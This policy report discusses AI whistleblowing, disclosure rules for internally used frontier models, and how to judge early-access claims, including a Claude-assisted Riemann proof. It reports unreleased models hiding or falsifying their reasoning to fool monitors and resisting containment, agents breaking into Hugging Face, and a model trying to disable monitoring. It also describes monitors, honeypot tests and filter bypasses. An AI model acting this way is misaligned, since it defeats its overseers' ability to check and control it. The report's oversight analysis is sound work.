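Congress could also weaken existing state protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a House draft from June that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state rules for AI development. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of the bills that came out of this draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In November, the bill's Democratic co-author was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

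### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic raised their concerns in the most public way. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. According to them, the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

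Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that its unreleased models were much stronger or that staff were worried. Anthropic's point about internal models is also a reason against the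 proposal to keep future models internal.

Anonymity let these people speak without immediately risking their jobs. It also let Mills compare accounts from two rival companies, which no employee could do openly. Similar complaints from both companies are harder to attribute to one bad manager than a single complaint from OpenAI would be. The sources also seem to have kept to general statements, warning of a danger without giving rivals a training method or attackers a way around a safeguard.

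The drawback is that readers can't weigh any one source, because they can't tell who had used the models, who had only heard about them at a meeting, or who worked at neither company. Twenty people who heard the same presentation provide little more evidence than one. Two dozen people also can't show that "many" employees agree, because the two companies employ thousands. And the companies can't easily answer a claim without a specific model, test or date.

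OpenAI's pretraining figures support the claim about the models' strength, and the Hugging Face break-in supports the one about containment. The claim about executives' motives is much harder to check. The claim about hidden reasoning is the most alarming and most needs published evidence, because companies rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. It deserves investigation by someone with access, but outsiders should not treat it as established.

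Some insiders can make part of the same case openly. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He revealed no confidential results. The statement provides no new evidence, but readers know who made it and what his job is. A junior engineer would have less freedom to write that.

### Retaliation

A company rarely admits that it has punished someone for raising a concern. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination allegation. The timing raises questions, but outsiders can't tell from it which account is true.

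SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That does little for someone who keeps their job but loses interesting work. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. A few quotations can't show how common this is, but they do suggest that a company that wants to hear about problems should follow the careers of people who report them for a year or two afterward.

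Legal protection can also come too late. Wilson and colleagues describe John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. Federal investigators took nearly four years over his case. Another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath, and he died by suicide before the questioning was finished. Wilson and colleagues also note that Boeing's whistleblowers did not know about one another, so none of them could show how widespread the problems were. The same could easily happen at an AI company that keeps each team's projects secret from the others.

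Before reporting anything serious, an employee should write a dated note of what they saw and whom they told, and keep copies of their own performance reviews. A tester should keep the agreement and any messages about its limits. A lawyer can advise on what else they may lawfully keep.

### Mistaken alarm

Honest people will sometimes be wrong about an unreleased model, because they often see one version for a short time. Most whistleblower laws protect a reasonable belief even if it turns out to be false. Labenz's mistake about how fast the safeguards would improve did little damage, because only a few people had heard his concern. If he had told a newspaper in October 2022 that OpenAI could not control its next model, he would have had trouble correcting the story after ChatGPT appeared, and editors might have been slower to believe the next tester.

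A person can reduce the risk of error by repeating the test, recording which checkpoint they used and asking the responsible team for its explanation. They should separate what they saw from what a colleague told them, and include facts that count against their view. Labenz did this well when he told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4 but was worried about its successor. An urgent warning shouldn't wait for certainty, because "I saw this twice and can't explain it" is enough for a manager to stop a test.

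### Revealing more than the concern requires

Wilson and colleagues point out that a whistleblower may not need to reveal any trade secrets, because a finding that the model is dangerous may be neither secret nor valuable, even if the company's method for testing safety is both.

Suppose an engineer learns that an unreleased model got out of a test and read a hospital's records, and that her company has decided not to tell the hospital. She has a lawyer and wants to report it to the California attorney general. Her report needs the date, the hospital's name, what the model read, who at the company knows, and how she found out. It does not need the model's benchmark scores, its release date or how it got out. Officials who want to know how it got out can demand that information from the company. She should not copy the whole project folder as proof, because it probably contains other patients'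 data and training code, and the company could then shift attention to what she took. If she later speaks to a journalist, she should leave out even more, because a newspaper may print the hospital's name, which the attorney general can keep confidential.

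## What companies should disclose about models they keep internal

The engineer in the last example has to decide whether anyone outside her company will learn that a model read a hospital's records, because the company has chosen to say nothing. Many of the dilemmas in earlier sections arise the same way. An insider knows something that outsiders need to know, the company hasn't published it, and the insider must keep quiet or break a promise. If companies reported regularly on the models they use internally, their staff would face this choice less often. An employee whose friend asks about unreleased models could send the latest report, and an outside tester who hears a false claim about what the best models can do could quote the report in reply.

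Regular reports would also help an employee who suspects that the company is hiding something, because a specific false statement is easier to report than a general worry about a model. For example, the company might write that experts review every change to its training code when the employee knows that they review only half. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A published report can therefore turn a disagreement about safety into a suspected breach of the law, which whistleblower rules are more likely to cover.

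### Fifteen things to disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, sets out what these reports could contain. It covers models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A public model also counts if staff give it this work, because its faults could still spread into the next model. The framework has 15 items in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

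On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models relate to the ones it sells, for instance whether one is a fine-tuned version of another. It would give scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and the share of its internal computing that these models used over the past month. It would also describe any large difference from its public models, such as a jump in hacking ability. Officials could then track how fast internal models were improving. A sharp rise in their computing use might also mean the company was automating its research.

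A competitor could use the same information to learn of a new training run long before release, or to see that a rival is moving its computing power into research and hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators about related models at once and the public after a short delay. They also suggest replacing raw computing figures with summaries. For example, a company could set its January computing use at 100 and report 150 for April, which reveals that use grew by half but not how many chips the company has. A rival may still react to the trend. If a summary would reveal too much, they suggest giving the figures only to regulators, or to outside reviewers under an NDA.

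A company would report what kinds of work its internal models do and how long they work without a person steering them, from seconds to days. It would also report what share of the changes to its training pipeline (the software and data that produce the next model) a human expert reviews, and how. This information would help outsiders judge how far an error could spread before anyone noticed. It could also show rivals a new way to use models, or draw criticism for weak oversight. The proposed solution is for companies to publish broad descriptions, such as "coding assistance", and give the details to trusted outsiders. Companies already publish some descriptions like this. For example, OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

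The percentage of changes reviewed means little unless the company also explains how reviewers checked them, since a reviewer may spend only ten seconds on each. And if models and staff make 10,000 changes in a month and experts review 95% of them, 500 still go unreviewed.

To disclose its safety mitigations, a company would list its safeguards, explain how it tried to defeat them, and give the model's scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor its reasoning. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. Companies can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness, but they should redact the details of safeguards or share them privately.

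Outside testers have found faults in companies' safeguards. A METR employee who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, and British and American government testers found ways around filters at Anthropic and OpenAI. These testers had private access, so their results support sharing details of safeguards with experts more than they support publishing those details.

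Companies could publish more about how far people can trust a model's written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how well monitoring it works. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one. Such figures would help outsiders judge an anonymous claim made in November that some unreleased models had written false reasoning to satisfy their monitors.

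The longest category, governance, would cover what a company forbids its internal models to do, such as changing their own weights or handling customer data unsupervised. The company would also describe its rules for staff, the worrying behaviour it watches for and how it plans to respond, and how it reviews all of this over time. It would give the rough number and seniority of the people with access, which helps outsiders judge whether a few insiders could misuse a powerful model. But a company may examine itself less closely if it must publish what it finds. Outside reviewers can promise to keep their findings confidential, which makes companies more candid, but the public then learns less.

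The paper recommends four items, one from each category, for a company that would find all 15 too much:

- the worrying behaviour it monitors and how it plans to respond;
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- the safeguards on its internal models;
- the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review, and how they do it.

This short list is sensible, though the last item may have to stay in private reports because it could reveal gaps in oversight. The paper also recommends disclosing recent incidents but leaves them out of the 15 items. Incidents arguably belong among the top four, since a company's past response to a misbehaving model is better evidence than its plans.

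Charnock and colleagues want companies to produce a new report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in each system card, because work unconnected with a release could go unreported. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, would never have prompted a report from a company that waited for a release.

Reporting every significant change has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. If a company publishes an extra report only when it has a new model, publishing the report reveals that the model exists, even if the text doesn't mention it, much as an occasional refusal to answer gives information away. A company could avoid this by sending the extra reports to a regulator and publishing the others on a fixed schedule.

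### What the law requires

SB 53 requires covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report in writing. These reports are often called quarterly, but a company can choose a longer interval if it is reasonable.

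According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, companies file their summaries through a secure portal. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and nobody can get them through a public records request. Each company's general safety framework is public, however, and must explain how the company manages risks from internal use. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes amendments that removed the bill's risk assessments for internally used models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

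The law requires a company to publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving someone the model mainly so they can evaluate or develop it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year, and have outside testers examine it, without having to publish a report on it.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must submit confidential summaries of risks from internal use on the same default schedule as in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee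 the law and receive developers' reports. The department can also make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to specify what the summaries should contain.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models when they put the model on the market. Delaney and colleagues note that this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models, and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. Companies must update the report when the risks change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. A model that is never put on the market may not get a report. Kwon and Casper found in *Internal Deployment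 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that the main document covering such a model is the company's general safety framework.

| Rule | Who reads the report | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Cal OES staff with a need to know | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The general framework, but not the summaries |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The general framework, but not the summaries |
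| EU code of practice | The European AI Office | At market launch, after material changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models on sale | Summaries, where publishing them helps to assess or reduce serious risks |

Kwon and Casper describe several weaknesses in these rules. California and New York require summaries, not the test results behind them, and neither state has a way to check them independently. Both laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company without defining the word, and neither explains which changes to a model require an earlier report. In comparison, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power stations, and drug companies must submit their plans for trials before testing begins. (Kwon and Casper wrote before New York's final amendments, but the department's new powers do not by themselves provide a check.)

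Incident reports are due sooner. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The EU code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. But California's SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Suppose an agent under test logs in to a foreign government's website without permission, hurts nobody and does little damage. The company would have to report this to California only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

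SB 53 does not require the company to tell the foreign government either, though data-breach laws might. Until the government hears from the company, it cannot check what the agent read or change its passwords. A quarterly report would be too slow, so companies should promise separately to warn the owner of an affected system, preferably within a day or two of identifying it.

### What a good risk report contains

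These laws let companies decide most of what goes in a report. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose a standard that would satisfy all three laws. They want each report to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It should cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees or contractors who misuse or steal them, and examine the means, motive and opportunity of each.

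If a model might sabotage the training of its successor, the company's report should cover the model's means, motive and opportunity. For means, it should give the model's scores on research and hacking tests and assess whether the model could act without detection. Evidence about motive comes from observed misbehaviour and from "honeypot" tests, which give the model a chance to do harm while apparently unwatched. Opportunity depends on what the model can access and who is watching it. If another AI system monitors the model, the report should state how many known bad actions that system catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

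A company can rely on a model's lack of ability only until its models improve. Restrictions and monitoring may fail in unexpected ways, particularly against a model that is better than its overseers at finding software flaws. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect evidence about motive to become the most important, although it is the hardest to get, because a model may behave well only while it detects signs of a test. They recommend evidence on ability, restrictions and monitoring, and motive, so that the whole case does not fail if one part is wrong.

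They also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, admit uncertainty and explain any missing evidence. METR, for example, explained in its assessment of GPT-5 that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary. The section on insiders should go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a list of access controls to plan a theft.

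A new report would be due within 14 days of a change that undermined the previous safety case. Small changes could wait for the next quarterly report, which might mostly repeat the last one. This should keep the work manageable, but the company decides whether its own safety case still holds and may be slow to conclude that it doesn't.

Part of the IAPS standard is a test of whether internal use adds meaningfully to the risk from AI systems that are already public. This is a fair way to judge whether an employee could do more harm with the internal model than with a public one. But if public models become more dangerous, the same test permits more dangerous internal ones. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which companies excuse weak internal rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

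### What companies said and did

In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, AI companies gave widely varying answers about how they manage internal use of their models. One company finished its outside safety tests before broad internal use, and another finished them only afterwards. A third finished the outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) beforehand, but not all the others. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. One kept all staff inputs to internal models, and all the models' outputs, for at least 30 days.

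OpenAI answered that models at or approaching the "Critical" level in its framework would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. It said it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It did not make clear what it required for models below that level. The survey recorded what companies said about themselves, and their practices may have changed since.

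Anthropic's reports on Mythos Preview in April 2026 came closer to what Charnock and IAPS want. The company published test results for a model that it did not plan to sell generally, and described the 24-hour review before broad internal use, which included a check for deliberate underperformance on tests. It also wrote that staff were on average about four times as productive with the model. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally trained Mythos Preview against its own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company was uncertain how much this had affected the final version.

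SB 53 may have required Anthropic to publish some of this. Mythos Preview probably counted as "deployed" once Anthropic's partners could use it for their own security work, so Anthropic would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by then. The law doesn't require the productivity figure or much of the other detail Anthropic published.

The public reports appeared six weeks after internal use began on 24 February. That was well within the 90 days that Charnock and colleagues would allow, though they would want a significant change reported sooner. Under the IAPS standard, a regulator would have received a full safety case by about 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether California received anything that early, because the summaries are secret.

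OpenAI has published how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment, along with its policy for staff who want to raise concerns. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it let METR publish an account of their behaviour the following month. This was fairly quick for an investigation of that size, but the victim was another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret. Regular reporting matters most for incidents that no outsider would notice, such as a model sabotaging a project inside OpenAI.

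### Objections to disclosure

Companies worry most about helping rivals and attackers. METR has conceded that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and asked companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for managing risk, not everything about their models. Most of the conflict is over detail. Suppose a company has an internal model that writes excellent code and once tried to switch off its own monitoring. The public report could read:

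> We use one model that is substantially better at programming than any we sell. It can work for several hours without supervision. Last quarter it tried once to disable a monitoring system. The attempt failed, and we have since restricted the model's access.

The regulator's copy would add the date, the method, the names of the systems and the number of people with access. A rival would learn little from the public version that it could not have guessed, and an attacker would learn even less. But the public version should omit a capability if just knowing that it is possible would help someone build a weapon.

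A report can also move markets, especially now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. News that its best internal model is far ahead of its products, or is too dangerous to sell, could change the share price. Publishing on a known date would let all investors learn the news together, so fewer people could profit from it beforehand. If a report is private, the officials who receive it may learn facts that are worth money, and they must neither trade on them nor pass them on. A listed company also has to consider whether its investors need to know what it has told only a regulator.

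A harder objection to answer is that companies will write reports to reassure. A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by giving ten good test results and leaving out the worrying one. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a published record can be used against them later. This seems too optimistic. A company that wants to raise money or avoid regulation has a strong reason to sound safe, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

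The IAPS rule that companies must explain missing evidence would help, because a reader could ask why a standard test was absent. Outside checks would help more. Charnock and colleagues point to METR's Frontier Risk Report, the first to compare risks from internal use across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their strongest internal models for the report. But METR depended on their cooperation, so this kind of access is weaker than an inspection that a company can't refuse. Anthropic's admission about its training mistake shows that a company will sometimes publish bad news, though nobody outside can know what else it found.

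Reports take staff time too. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, and less afterwards because it already runs many of the tests. They did not estimate how much work this would be. Delaney and colleagues add that reports are useful only if regulators can assess them, so California and New York will need staff who can recognise a weak safety case.

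### Whether to delay public release

Some people think releasing models sooner is the better remedy for public ignorance. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company should not delay a release unless it also slows development and internal use. The essay cites Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, and blames the US government for delaying Claude Fable through export controls and for restricting GPT-5.6.

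The argument depends on how a company uses a model before releasing it. If staff use the model to build its successor, the model's goals can influence the successor's. Testing the successor just before public release would then be too late, because a misaligned model may already have shaped it and may be able to pass the tests by pretending to be safe. Meanwhile, the public has seen only weaker models and has little reason to prepare or demand action, while a few people at the company control the strongest system. The essay adds that giving a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a full release, because many kinds of people need to try a model before anyone understands what it can do.

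Early release also has risks. The author thought that models at the level of Mythos Preview posed little risk of global catastrophe, but people could still use its hacking ability to do a lot of lesser damage, such as disabling a hospital's computers for a week. Mistakenly releasing a later model that could help someone make a biological weapon might kill many people. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that keeping the strongest models from the public might be the best protection against misuse for some time, if companies could sustain it.

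The author thinks the biggest drawback of releasing a model may be that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Competitors can use the model in their own research or train their own models on its answers. A company can try to block this, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a determined rival may find a way around it.

The essay also lists SB 53 among policies that may widen the gap between internal and public models. Under the law, a company that releases a model must publish its risk assessments, while one that keeps the model internal can send a confidential summary instead. This gives companies a reason to keep models internal, though it probably has little effect on those that already publish long system cards. Requiring a short public report in both cases would remove most of this incentive.

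Reports can't replace release entirely. A programmer who uses a model for a week learns things she couldn't learn from a table of scores, and she can check the company's claims herself. But legislators and hospitals can learn from reports what to prepare for, without attackers getting the model. When a company has a good reason to keep a model from the public, it should publish the reason, the model's main dangerous abilities and the date when it will next review the decision, so that nobody has to leak this information.

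## How early access shapes outside opinion, and how to weigh a claim

Few legislators or hospital managers read a company's risk reports. They are more likely to hear about an unreleased model from someone who has used it, or from a news story about a problem it has solved. These accounts may be accurate, and at first they are often the only evidence available. But the company usually decides who sees the model and what they see it do, and people who hear these accounts can't try the model themselves.

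### Demonstrations, reviews and private conversations

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, described one such demonstration in his essay *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023). In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, without training it specifically on the questions. He expected this to take two or three years. That September he watched OpenAI's model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and answer six open-ended questions. An outside expert gave the exam the top mark. Gates decided he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface.

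This was a better test than most demonstrations, because Gates chose the exam and an outsider marked it. But OpenAI had months to prepare for that exam, and Gates had little chance in one afternoon to look for things the model did badly. He also owned shares in Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. His judgement held up when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the public could try it. By then he had believed in the advance for six months, and because executives and ministers consult him, he could have influenced many people in that time without publishing anything.

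One early verdict on GPT-5 did not last. Shortly before the launch in August 2025, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters to try the model. One of them, Simon Willison, wrote on his blog that he had signed an NDA and a video release, and that OpenAI had paid him for a couple of hours of experiments in front of a camera crew. Another, Theo Browne, who makes videos about programming, praised GPT-5 very highly when it came out. Within days he published a second video, *I was wrong about GPT-5*, saying the model no longer worked as well for him as it had during early access.

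Altman said OpenAI's software for choosing which model answers each ChatGPT question had broken on launch day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable. That could explain disappointment with ChatGPT, but not with GPT-5 used through other companies' programming tools. The released version may have differed from the one Browne tested, or he may have noticed more faults once he used it for ordinary work. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart. Browne deserves credit for correcting himself when it could have lost him his next invitation, but people who saw only his first video still had the wrong impression.

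Private conversations leave even less for anyone to check. In September 2026, OpenAI staff told Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, that an internal model had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Buckmaster was working on similar problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. By Buckmaster's account, Alpöge texted to ask for the exact statement of the result and received it. Few listeners ask for that much detail. Usually an insider says only that something big is coming, and the listener repeats it to friends. After a week, ten people seem to confirm the rumour when they are all repeating the same person's claim.

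### How early impressions go wrong

A company that wants attention will invite people who have an audience and already like its kind of product. All five of OpenAI's guests worked with AI tools. A lawyer or a nurse would have tried different tasks and might have found faults that programmers don't run into.

Which demonstrations staff choose to show affects outside opinion as much as which guests they invite. Suppose a model completes a task correctly 30% of the time. If staff run it ten times, they have about a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A visitor who sees only a successful run can't tell this model from one that succeeds every time. Staff can mislead visitors this way unintentionally, by reusing examples they remember working.

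Reviewers also know that the company can leave them out next time. They can protect their access without lying by describing the best results in detail and mentioning the failures in one line. An embargo adds to the pressure, since everyone publishes at the same hour and a cautious review attracts fewer readers than an excited one.

Early access can affect a person's judgement even when nobody is paying them. They compare the new model with the old one they know well, and they haven't had time to tire of its habits. Thousands of people post a public model's mistakes within hours of its release, but an early tester bound by an NDA hears almost no such reports. Labenz, for example, was right about GPT-4's power but too pessimistic about its safeguards.

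### Alpöge's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis

A company can also publish a result from a model that nobody else can use. The most important case so far began on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares started trading. Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

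Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and study where it equals zero. It equals zero at every negative even number. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error there is at most about 1.1 million, and a similar limit holds for numbers far too large to check by counting.

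Alpöge adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then suggested how long the chain should be and made dozens of similar contributions that left him "in awe". Alpöge's method also covered the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

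He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. He wrote that a conventional version would be unreadable, at more than 250,000 pages, and several news organisations repeated the page count. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he has since apologised for a joke about the page count, so it is a poor guide to the proof's real length.

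Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Mathematicians normally publish proofs to show others why something is true, but they learned very little from this one at first. Still, if Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, the result might have stayed an Anthropic secret for months. Releasing the code let anyone with a powerful enough computer start checking it that day.

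### How outsiders checked the proof

A Lean file can pass all of Lean's checks and still prove the wrong thing, for example if the author has stated a slightly easier theorem or added an assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, issued it as a joint statement the day after the release.

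They began with the statement of the hypothesis. It was already in their library, where specialists in Lean and number theory had reviewed it, so Alpöge had not written it himself. Dozens of people then compiled his code without errors and got the same output file. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem exactly matched the library's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any harmful code hidden in the original. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

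In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the check with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which might worry a suspicious reader, but he published his scripts so others could repeat it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran his own check and posted the results.

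On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six separate checkers had accepted it by the next day.

By early December there was very little doubt that the proof was correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says it could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. People are much further from understanding the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three companies' AI models, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the proof extremely likely to be correct but said no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar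 la hipótesis de Riemann*.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Citing the BBC, Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The lack of a prize therefore doesn't show that mathematicians doubt the proof.

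A second proof may exist. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has worked without AI for almost 12 years on a different approach, and on the same day he released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, thinks it is credible. Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. He avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without credit.

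### The message to Amodei and the share sale

Alpöge wrote that the result came together late on Sunday 15 November, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading. He messaged Amodei, starting with "Hypothetically, if I were to have…", and eventually asked to announce the result. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", without saying what it was, and that Anthropic's leaders shared his view of how to proceed. The rules on publicity around a share sale are an obvious candidate, but nobody at Anthropic has confirmed this. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that the company declined to comment.

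He called the timing "horrible", took responsibility for not waiting longer, and said the obvious cynical explanation was false. Decent evidence supports him. Anthropic had already sold its shares, so an announcement a week earlier would have done more to raise the price. The news didn't start a rally either. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* that the shares fell to $76 the following Tuesday, below the $83 that investors had paid in the offering, though other news was also hurting AI companies that week.

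On the other hand, Anthropic's staff still owned shares that they hoped to sell later, and a famous theorem is good advertising for Claude whenever it is announced. People who bought shares in the offering also didn't know about a result that a few insiders had known about for days. We can't tell from the published facts what Alpöge and Amodei intended. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true don't need to know this, because the checking programs work the same way whatever the author's motives were.

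### Mistaking a true report for promotion

A reader who dismissed Alpöge's note on Friday as publicity for the share sale was wrong by Saturday afternoon. The mistake was understandable, since people have claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis many times, Alpöge worked for the company that would benefit, and he admitted that he didn't fully understand the argument. But the reader should have noticed that he had also published what others needed to check whether he was wrong. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, noticed this at once and put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%, but warned that someone had to confirm what the code proved.

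Forecasts had led people to expect a solution much later. A week earlier, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated in October that people and AI might solve the problem by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Mowshowitz describes someone asking Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. Claude gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later identified its biggest error as failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

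An earlier result had also encouraged low expectations. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude had made progress on a related question about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Maynard said that none of the approaches in the August paper offered a route to it, and Anthropic agreed. They may well have been right about those techniques, since the November proof used a different method. But anyone who took this as a judgement of the models' abilities would have been badly surprised three months later.

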